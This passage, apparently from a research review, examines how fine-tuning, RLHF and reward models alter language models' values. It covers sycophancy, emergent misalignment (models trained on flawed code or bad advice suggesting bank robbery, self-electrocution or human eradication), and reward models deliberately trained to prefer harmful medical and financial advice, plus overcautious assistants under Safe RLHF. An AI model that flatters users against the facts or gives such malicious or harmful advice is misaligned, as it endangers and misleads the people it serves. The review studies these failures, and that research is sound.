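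Li and colleagues repeated both tests with a hostile instruction telling the model it did not need to follow human morals. Scores got worse on both, with more yes answers about stereotypes and more no answers about wrong acts, so the models were not just repeating one word regardless of context. But training still raised the share of yes answers on both tests, so these results don't rule out a greater tendency to say yes as the cause of the change in scores after training.

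The trained models also need to be tested on acts that are not wrong. If they called 61% of wrong acts wrong and 60% of innocent ones too, they could barely tell the two apart, but they could do so much better if they called only 20% of innocent acts wrong. Changing half the questions to ask whether an act is acceptable would also separate moral judgment from a tendency to answer yes.

Research on newer models gives some reason to think that training an assistant can shift its answers to moral questions toward one word, in this case "no". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models moral dilemmas in logically equivalent wordings. Most of the models favored "no", so their advice flipped with the wording, while people's did not. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*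 that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had this bias and the version before chatbot training did not.

Braun reports that models also prefer to answer "no" in tasks outside ethics, on legal texts. He first had five models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". He then asked yes/no questions about the same English texts, with "no" standing for the second option, and the number of answers for that option rose by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means, but his results for reversed questions don't support this. When he asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" stood for the first option, all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen that option under the neutral wording. They may instead lean toward rejecting a statement. On a model with either habit, the tests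 by Li and colleagues would err in the other direction and show too little bias and too many ethical mistakes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral choices.

### Sycophancy

Li and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement with stereotypes to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the word for a model's tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied beliefs, even when they conflict with the facts or good judgment. For instance, an assistant might accept a mistaken calculation because the user seems sure of it.

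Anthropic's comparisons could well train a model to favor replies that match the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis of the data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer such replies. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Anthropic's workers did both, but nobody has yet directly compared this arrangement with one in which different people write the prompts and judge the replies.

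Sycophancy and a habit of saying yes would lead to different answers on the ethics test. Many of its items are in the first person, such as one about squinting at another student's exam. A sycophantic model would reassure the speaker by answering "no, this was not wrong", which counts as an error. The trained models said yes more often, which fits a habit of saying yes better than sycophancy. This is weak evidence, because small models may not treat the speaker as the user. The stereotype test doesn't separate the two explanations well either, because it presents a statement without saying that the user believes it.

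### Tracing the changes to training examples

To find out which comparisons caused the changes, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training the model again. The standard formula is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(training example).

Each ∇L is a gradient, a list of how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The influence is large when the two examples move the parameters along the same line. Inverting H is impossible in practice for billions of parameters, so Li and colleagues used an approximation on a compressed version of each training update. For PPO, they traced influence through the reward model because its scores guide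 the assistant's training.

They then reversed the sign of the scores, so that positive scores marked examples that had helped cause the observed change, and scaled them to between −1 and 1. When they picked out comparisons that looked harmful to a human reader, the scores mostly matched that judgment. They did not test the scores directly by removing high-scoring examples and retraining.

The method also can't determine whether a model has just learned to say "yes". Its test examples contrast a model's answers after a stage of training with its answers before. If a model went from "no" to "yes" on the ethics questions, comparisons that encourage "yes" will get high scores for ethics even if they have nothing to do with right and wrong.

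### Compassion toward animals

Helpfulness training can harm another value by making an assistant agree with the user. It might also weaken a value that its training examples leave out. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion toward animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpful answers and another on 5,000 coding examples. A separate language model then graded the models' answers to 30 English questions involving animals.

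The score was 60.2% before fine-tuning, 35.7% after helpfulness training and 65.2% after coding training. The 24.5-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 33 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of the 30 test questions. The rise after coding training could easily be chance.

One question came from a farmer considering a cull of wild horses that were damaging his pasture. The helpfulness-trained model's answer covered permits and costs and scored 0%. The coding-trained model's answer also listed culling first, but it raised ethical concerns, suggested fertility control and relocation, and scored 100%. The test thus gives higher scores to answers that bring up animals' interests unprompted, which a brief, practical answer is unlikely to do.

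General damage to the model could explain some of the drop. On control questions, the helpfulness-trained model scored 22%, compared with 56% before fine-tuning and 78% after coding training. The researchers also found that 2 of the 20 outputs they checked were partly garbled. The helpful answers came from a dataset with known quality problems. The experiment had no third subject for comparison, so it can't show whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful to compassion or coding training is unusually harmless.

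A companion test of broader moral reasoning gave unstable results. The coding-trained model led by 25.5 points on 67 English scenarios in one run, but by only 2.8 points on the same scenarios in a run that added Hindi and Malay. The result on animals was more stable. When the researchers repeated that test alongside other languages, the model led by 32 points on the English questions.

Seawell and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Compassion scores fell to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training, so this time coding training did not preserve compassion. The two runs used different reward models and different prompts, and either difference could explain the gap in scores.

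### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues expected similar trends in models above 7 billion parameters. Later studies are relevant to this prediction, but they used different training, different tests or both.

Two other papers give some support to their finding that fine-tuning caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of several sizes through training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's values, while later preference training rarely changes them. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning before RLHF seemed to make existing biases harder to remove.

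Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, used similar tests on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but studied training for step-by-step reasoning instead of general preferences. After GRPO training, the average share of stereotyped responses rose from 4.9% to 14.4% under neutral instructions. Their ethics test measured the accuracy of "wrong" or "not wrong" verdicts, so a model could not score high as easily by favoring one verdict. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 53.3%, while refusals to answer rose from 0.5% to 15.8%. If refusals counted as errors, accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 59% to 63%. But for another group of models, accuracy and refusals add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both correct answers and refusals. Privacy did not always suffer, since models that learned reasoning by imitating a stronger model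 leaked less private information than before.

Most of the evidence at 70 billion parameters compares finished models. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared Llama-2-70B with its RLHF version and found signs that the RLHF version exaggerated the positions of some political parties. The comparison covers all the stages of training together, so RLHF itself may not be the cause. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a task when its content conflicts with their trained views. Faithfulness on such content fell by 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. A large model may therefore override a user where sycophancy would lead it to agree, so larger models can't be assumed to cause harm in the same direction as small ones.

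### From the assistant back to the reward model

Li and colleagues measured assistants, and most of what they found can't be attributed to a reward model. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use one, caused most of the loss of truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping. DPO has no separate reward model either. The evidence about the reward model comes from the changes between fine-tuning and PPO, chiefly the additional privacy leaks, the further drop in ethics errors and the small drop in toxicity.

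Even a change during PPO is hard to interpret. Shapira and colleagues derived what happens to any behavior when training reaches the exact optimum of the objective given earlier. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behavior and 0 for the rest. Then

new share − old share = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over answers from the starting model. A behavior becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to get high scores, even if the reward model is responding to something else about them, such as their length.

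The size of a change in an assistant's behavior is a poor guide to the strength of the reward model's preference. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, and the reward model's scores differ only in that every agreeing answer gets an extra d. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(d/β). Raising agreement from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by 6, which requires d = β · log 6. With β = 0.05, the setting that Li and colleagues used for PPO, d is only 0.09. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a predicted 52% chance that people prefer the agreeing answer. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but a nearly neutral reward model could still change an assistant a great deal.

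A reward model that favors agreement can also have little effect on the assistant. If the starting model almost never agrees with false claims, the covariance is close to zero for moderate differences in score, so training barely changes how often the assistant agrees with them. The same reward model could do much more harm if the starting model agreed with false claims more often.

Scoring matched answers with the reward model itself avoids these problems. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the answers with public reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of N answers, increasing N made sycophancy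 more common on those questions and less common on the others.

They also found that an assistant trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it started from. But the public reward models favored the correction on most of the questions, so the PPO result does not show that reward models generally favor agreement over truth.

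## Reward models trained to prefer harmful advice in one subject area

The experiments on HH-RLHF changed the value between training and testing, and usually the subject too. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, changed only the subject. They trained reward models to prefer harmful advice about medicine or money, then tested them on careers, law, sports and other subjects in which the models had always preferred sound advice. The preference for harm spread to nearly all of these subjects. A control experiment, which trained the same models to prefer polite answers, comes closer to testing whether learned judgments about one value carry over to another.

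### Emergent misalignment in language models

The idea came from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating human eradication.

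How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said that the flawed code was for a security course. But when Nadaf repeated this comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.5–8.0% of answers were misaligned with the course version and 1.8–5.2% with the original.

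Training on bad advice can cause emergent misalignment, as training on flawed code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated correct and incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any one of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, with a grading model that rewarded inaccurate answers. A faulty reward can therefore cause emergent misalignment even when the training data contains no bad answers to copy.

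### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns from its original training texts to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. They think strengthening one of these personas makes bad advice more likely and also changes answers on other subjects. They looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into patterns people can often interpret. One pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers.

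Nadaf found a related pattern in a Qwen model before any harmful training, by comparing the model's activity when the same text came from a "reckless" speaker and from a "careful" one. Blocking this pattern throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the original pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn the bad advice without becoming more broadly misaligned.

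Another explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes earlier work arguing that a general tendency to misbehave has lower loss on the training data and is more stable than a habit confined to one subject. Puri and Prakash add that, in the same work, a model did learn the narrow habit when it was penalized for departing from the original model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a persona is the right description, because the misbehavior weakens as test questions get further from the training questions. They measured each test question's distance from the average training question in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the trained model's answers were. The correlation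 would be weaker for single questions, since they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer with the best fit. The pattern did not appear consistently when they instructed models to play an evil character instead of training them. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same.

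The two views are partly compatible, since questions that resemble the training data might evoke a persona more strongly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied from question to question and could be partly predicted from the model's activity before the harmful training.

### A thousand pairs of bad advice

Puri and Prakash used two strong public reward models with 8 billion parameters, one built from Llama and one from Qwen. The models' developers had trained them on 26 million preference pairs. The numbers below are for the Llama-based model unless stated otherwise.

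A language model wrote questions in the voice of ordinary people, each with a plausible but harmful answer, and then wrote sound answers in a separate step. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound answer says that a doctor needs to see the child that day, and the harmful one says that a call or an emergency visit is usually unnecessary. The users never state a belief or a plan, so the reward model can't prefer the harmful answer for agreeing with them. Half of the harmful answers recommend something dangerous and half advise against something necessary, which keeps the reward model from simply learning to prefer action or caution.

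One copy of the reward model was trained on 1,000 medical pairs and another on 1,000 financial pairs, with the harmful answer labeled as better in every pair. Training took 63 steps and used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights and adjusts those instead of the original ones. Both copies were tested on 799 new pairs from eight subject areas. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so that the reward models could not succeed by recognizing the style of the model that wrote the training pairs.

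Before training, the reward model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 pairs. The table shows how often it scored the harmful answer higher after training. The politeness column shows results from the control experiment. The last row uses eight open-ended questions from Betley's group, with 100 pairs of answers to each.

| Test questions | Trained on politeness | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice |
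|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Financial | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home and DIY safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medical | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| All eight areas | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The paper gives two overall rates for the financial model, 97.6% and 95.5%. The eight rates in the table average 97.6%, so the 95.5% listed under the same eight rates in a comparison with language models can't be their average. It is consistent with the 94.9% given there for the seven areas outside finance, so 95.5% and 94.9% may both come from an earlier run, but Puri and Prakash do not explain the difference.

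Measured against the correct labels, the financial model's accuracy fell from 100% to 2.4%. It could still tell sound advice from harmful advice almost perfectly, but it now preferred the harmful advice. The medical model failed differently on relationship advice, where its 55% accuracy was close to guessing.

On RewardBench 2, the overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training. Both scores were still above the untouched Qwen-based model's 77.9. Safety scores also stayed high, at 85.3 and 89.8, down from 96.3. The training had therefore not taught the models to prefer every kind of harm, and a developer who checked only the benchmark would have had little reason to suspect them.

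### What training on politeness did

Training on any 1,000 pairs from a narrow subject area might disturb a reward model, however they are labeled. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a third copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as better. The original model had only a weak preference between the two answers and chose the politer one 40% of the time.

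After this training, the model still preferred sound advice in 90.5% of the test pairs, so the reversal in the other two models must have come from the harmful labels. But the average margin in favor of sound advice fell from 37.1 to 3.0.

Training cut the average margin about twelvefold, from 37.1 to 3.0, and the standard deviation about sixfold, from 13.3 to 2.3. Scores have no fixed scale, so a sixfold reduction in all the margins would not affect how the model ranks answers. But the average margin also fell relative to the spread, from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3, and this causes mistakes. In a normal distribution, an average of 1.3 standard deviations above zero leaves about 9% of cases below zero, close to the 9.5% of pairs that the model got wrong after training. Pairwise accuracy reflects this loss only in the pairs whose margin has crossed zero.

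The control is the study's only real change of value, from politeness in training to soundness in the test. The model had judged soundness perfectly at the start, so the control measures how well the model keeps an existing judgment when trained on another value. After training, it preferred harmful advice in 22% of pairs about medicine, the subject used for training, and in 8% of the others. When Puri and Prakash adjusted all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, these figures rose to 40% and 16%.

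The politer answers also differed in other ways, so politeness may not have caused these mistakes. They were 29% longer, contained more hedging words and tended to leave out specifics, such as the possible causes of a headache. The harmful answers in the test also hedged more than the sound ones, and Puri and Prakash describe them as more reassuring. The model may therefore have chosen some harmful answers because it had learned to prefer vague, reassuring ones. On the open-ended questions, where the harmful answers hedged slightly less than the sound ones, it preferred the harmful answer in only 0.1% of pairs.

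### Two changes inside the reward model

To see how the training worked, Puri and Prakash examined the numbers from which the reward model computes its score. At the last token of an answer, the network produces a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The scoring layer is a second arrow, and

score = (length of the first) × (length of the second) × cos(angle between them).

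Training hardly changed the lengths, so the angle determines the score. The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°. The table shows the angles for the average sound answer and the average harmful answer, with the resulting average scores.

| Reward model | Sound advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9°, score 30.1 | 92.8°, score −7.0 |
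| Trained on politeness | 89.9°, score 0.1 | 91.1°, score −2.9 |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 90.0°, score 0.0 | 89.0°, score 2.6 |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 90.3°, score −0.8 | 88.9°, score 2.8 |

All three kinds of training brought the arrows for sound and harmful answers closer together. The typical angle between the two answers in a pair fell from 27.6° to about 4°, and both ended up nearly perpendicular to the scoring arrow, where scores are close to zero. Puri and Prakash call this compression. Training with harmful labels also produced a small tilt that left the harmful answers 1.1° to 1.4° closer to the scoring arrow than the sound ones.

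Puri and Prakash conclude that narrow training compresses the arrows whatever the labels are, and that the labels then determine which answer scores higher. After 10 of the 63 steps, the arrows had already moved much closer together, but the models still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs. This timing is weak evidence for a separate first stage, because the average margin went from 37 in favor of sound advice to 3 in favor of harmful advice and had to pass through small values. The control is better evidence because it shows compression without a reversal of preference.

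The tilt does not explain the reversal either, because with the lengths fixed, a tilt toward the scoring arrow is equivalent to a higher average score. The scoring arrow turned by less than half a degree, so training changed how the network represented the answers but barely changed the final scoring rule.

One possible cause of the compression lies in the training recipe. Puri and Prakash added a reward-centering term to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a coefficient of 0.01. Such a term keeps scores near zero, usually by adding

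0.01 · (s₁ + s₂)²

to the loss for each pair. Suppose both answers in a politeness pair start with a score of 30, the original average for sound advice. The term then adds 0.01 × 60² = 36 to the loss, while the Bradley–Terry loss for two equal scores is only 0.69. Training would at first mostly push the scores of sound answers down toward zero. This matches the table, in which sound advice fell by 30 points after politeness training and harmful advice, which those pairs did not contain, moved by only 4.

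DPO has no centering term, and when Puri and Prakash used it to train language models on the harmful pairs, the arrows moved farther apart. This result is only suggestive, because DPO also differs from reward-model training in other ways. Puri and Prakash did not train a reward model without the centering term, and the margins may have shrunk because of this setting more than because of narrow training in general.

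### One value in many subjects

In both the harmful training and the eight test areas, the standard was whether the advice would harm the person who followed it. The main result therefore concerns transfer between subject areas, not between values. It suggests that the reward model judges the soundness of advice in much the same way whatever the subject. If the model had a separate standard for medicine, training could have reversed it without affecting how the model judged legal or career advice.

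The benchmark scores give some evidence of whether the reversal spread to other values. Some harmful answers relied on false claims. One financial answer, for example, misstated a comparison between card interest and an employer's pension contributions by a factor of about ten. If the models had learned to prefer falsehood in general, their factuality scores on RewardBench 2 should have collapsed. Instead, they fell from 84.4 to 76.7 after medical training and to 77.8 after financial training. But the factuality prompts also look less like requests for advice, so the subject and format changed along with the value.

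The open-ended questions have the same problem. For a user who has had enough of their husband, the medical model preferred harm in 69% of the pairs and the financial model in 90%. The rates were 21% and 68% for a request for quick money, 1% and 18% for a question about what the assistant would do as ruler of the world, and 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. Requests for help with one's own life resemble the training pairs most, so the results fit the decline with distance that Li, Dai and colleagues found in language models, though Puri and Prakash did not measure distance. A weak original preference for sound answers does not explain the differences, because the preference reversed most often on the husband question, where the original average margin of 39.8 was among the largest.

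The questions also differ in the kind of harm involved. Bad medical advice hurts the person who asked, whereas a bad answer about ruling the world is more likely to express a wish to dominate other people. A reward model could learn to prefer harmful medical advice without learning to prefer answers that express such a wish. The drop from 87.6% to 16.9% could therefore reflect the difference in subject, the difference in the value being judged, or both. Testing malicious opinions in medical conversations, and harmful personal advice in unfamiliar formats, would help separate these explanations.

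Domingues and colleagues provide better evidence on several values, though for language models. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, leaving out test questions from the subject used in training. On average, deception rose by 43% of the largest possible increase, discrimination by 24%, sycophancy by 13%, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by 4%. Matched training on good answers raised none of these and lowered deception. Harmful training in one subject can therefore damage several values, but by very different amounts.

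They also found that a single common factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation in the eight behaviors, but this does not show that the values share one mechanism. Before calculating the figure, they subtracted the average result for each training dataset, so most of the remaining variation was between models. Ministral-3-14B got much worse on nearly everything, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Training that affected some models more than others would produce a large common factor even if each value had its own mechanism.

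### The same pairs in language models

Puri and Prakash also trained the two language models behind the reward models, using the same 1,000 pairs. A language model gives no score, so they compared the average log-probability per token of each answer. Before training, Llama gave the harmful answer the higher average in 24.8% of the test pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers raised this to 54.2% for medicine and 56.1% for finance, and DPO raised it to 66.8% and 71.2%. The gap between DPO and the reward models was wider for Qwen, where DPO reached about 30% and the reward models reached 91.5% and 95.7%.

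Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models to having their preferences reversed. The comparison is uneven, though, because it measures the language model's preferences by the probability of each answer, which depends on wording as well as on the quality of the advice. Before any harmful training, Llama gave the harmful answer a higher probability in 47% of the relationship pairs, while the reward model scored it higher in none. Probability was therefore a poor measure of the language model's judgment. Asking the language model directly which advice was better would be a fairer test.

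After supervised fine-tuning, between 1.2% and 8% of the language models' answers to the eight open-ended questions were misaligned. After DPO, none of 800 answers were, even though DPO had made Llama assign a higher probability to the harmful answer in about 70% of the advice pairs. A model's preference between two given answers therefore does not reliably predict what it will write.

Puri and Prakash did not train an assistant with one of the reversed reward models. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment suggests that doing so could cause broad misalignment, although their grader was a language model instructed to reward inaccuracy. The small margins would offer little protection, because RLHF can turn even slight differences in score into large changes in behavior. However, an assistant that almost never writes harmful advice might still avoid becoming broadly misaligned.

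## Training on several values at once with separate scores

Reward models often fail on values that their training labels leave out. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on either helpfulness or harmlessness alone, and each scored far below chance on the other value. Developers can avoid relying on transfer by collecting labels for each value and training a separate score on each. They then need a rule for combining the scores, because the most helpful answer may not be the safest. Scores trained on separate labels may also measure nearly the same thing. In one widely used dataset, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness are very highly correlated.

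### Weights, constraints and merged models

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, describe the general problem by replacing the single reward in RLHF with a function g of several scores. Training then maximizes the average of

g(r₁(x, y), …, rₙ(x, y)) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The simplest choice for g is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. With a helpfulness score R and a cost C that rises with harm, this becomes R − νC, where ν is the amount of helpfulness that cancels out one unit of cost. A constraint puts a limit on the cost instead:

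maximize R subject to C ≤ 0.

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a former landlord, and the assistant can give one of three answers. A positive harm score means the answer is harmful.

| Answer | R | C | R − 0.5C | R − 1.2C | R − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter that threatens to publish the landlord's home address | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| A letter and instructions for small claims court | 3 | −1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
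| A refusal to discuss legal disputes | 0 | −3 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 6 |

The constraint rules out the threat and selects the court instructions, the more helpful of the two remaining answers. A weighted sum selects the threat when ν is 0.5 and the refusal when ν is 2. It selects the court instructions only if ν is between 1 and 1.5. High values of ν select the refusal because a lower cost still raises the weighted sum even when the answer is already harmless. If the court instructions had a helpfulness score of 2 instead of 3, no value of ν would select them.

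In practice, the constraint usually applies to the average cost over many answers, which makes it weaker. An assistant that gave the threat half the time and the court instructions the other half would have an average cost of 0 and an average helpfulness of 4, so it would satisfy the limit even though half its answers were harmful. Lowering the limit to −1 solves the problem in this example, because the best policy is then to always give the court instructions.

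Developers can also train one assistant for each value and merge their parameters. A method called Reward Soup takes a weighted average:

θ = a · θ_helpful + (1 − a) · θ_harmless.

Here θ is the full list of a network's parameters. Changing the value of a takes seconds and needs no further training, so users could choose the balance themselves. But a network's behavior is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good assistants may not produce a good one.

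### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a constraint to train an assistant for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm, and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Both rankings cover the same answers, so unlike in Anthropic's data, the subject of a conversation doesn't reveal which standard applies.

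Workers ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because a single overall preference forces each worker to decide how to weigh the two values. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, and two workers who agree on both points may still disagree on which answer is better overall. Pairs of workers agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the harmlessness comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers' approval rate for the labels was at least 90% with separate rankings and below 80% with the single preference.

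A constraint needs a cost score with a meaningful zero, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide one because it depends only on differences. Dai and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂).

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and C₂ that of the other, and s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The added terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A model trained without these terms ranked 69.5% of the test pairs correctly but classified only 55.4% of the answers correctly as safe or harmful. In the first round of training, the full cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs and classified 95.6% of answers correctly.

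The assistant's training then solves

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ · J_C,

where J_R is the average helpfulness score, J_C is the average cost plus a margin d, and λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between adjusting the assistant and adjusting λ. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers lose more reward. If the average is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

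Once λ settles at a fixed value, the assistant is maximizing R − λC, which is an ordinary weighted sum. The constraint's main practical advantage is that it finds a suitable weight automatically and can change it during training. To test whether this mattered, Dai and colleagues trained seven assistants with fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one value at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those assistants still improved less than the one trained with the constraint.

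The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small assistant, and ran three rounds of labeling and training, adding their own red-teaming prompts from the second round on. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. When human judges compared the final assistant with the original, its Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean that judges would prefer the final assistant's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

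Alpaca-7B had a lot of room to improve on both values, so these gains don't show that the conflict disappears in a well-trained assistant. Many of the evaluation prompts also came from the 14 harm categories or from red teaming, so they are a limited test of how the assistant handles everyday requests. The advantage of separate labels is clearer, because when the researchers trained on the same first-round answers with a single overall preference, helpfulness improved notably but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

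### Comparisons with later methods

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, merged models in a different way. For each value, they trained one assistant with DPO on the normal labels and another with the labels reversed. The difference between the two sets of parameters is the preference vector for that value:

φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful.

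They then added the vectors for both values to the starting model:

θ = θ_base + η₁ · φ_helpful + η₂ · φ_harmless.

The coefficients η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each value, and developers can add a vector for a third value without retraining the first two.

The table compares this method (with both coefficients set to 1) to four others on three base models. Each cell shows GPT-4o's average ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. BFPO is Zhang and colleagues' method, which combines the labels before training. It prefers the more helpful answer if that answer is safe, and the less helpful one if only that one is safe. Safe-first DPO compares two answers on helpfulness if both are safe, and on harmlessness otherwise.

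| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.81 / 8.60 | 4.90 / 8.70 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.94 / 8.44 | 3.40 / 8.47 |
| BFPO | 5.24 / 5.66 | 5.42 / 5.94 | 4.73 / 5.89 |
| Safe-first DPO | 5.34 / 6.37 | 5.60 / 6.53 | 4.90 / 6.31 |
| Preference vectors | 5.64 / 7.89 | 6.09 / 8.04 | 4.97 / 7.36 |

Preference vectors produced the most helpful assistant on all three base models, and Reward Soup produced the most harmless. These results don't show which method is better overall, because they cover only one setting of each, and a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness might have reversed the order. Safe RLHF did worse than Reward Soup on both values with two of the base models. Its low helpfulness on Mistral-7B fits Liang and colleagues' complaint that Safe RLHF can make assistants too cautious.

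Preference vectors beat BFPO and safe-first DPO on both values with every base model. All three methods learn from preference pairs without a reward model, so this is some evidence for training on each value separately. The size of the parameter change may also matter. If normal and reversed labels move the parameters equally far in opposite directions, their difference is twice as large as the change from normal training alone. A fair test would also double the changes from the other two methods.

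The result for harmlessness depends on the measure as well. Liang and colleagues also scored the answers with Perspective API, an automatic detector of toxic language. Reward Soup and Safe RLHF got the two worst scores on both Llama models, although GPT-4o had rated them among the most harmless methods. The two measures can reasonably disagree, because polite instructions for a crime are harmful but not toxic.

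### When two ratings measure nearly the same thing

Separate scores help only if the labels behind them differ. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA had at least three people rate each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table shows how closely each of the other ratings follows helpfulness. Its last column uses the arcsine formula to estimate how often a judge using only helpfulness would correctly pick which of two answers rates higher on the other quality. The estimate is rough because the published correlations are between ratings of single answers, not between the differences in ratings within a pair.

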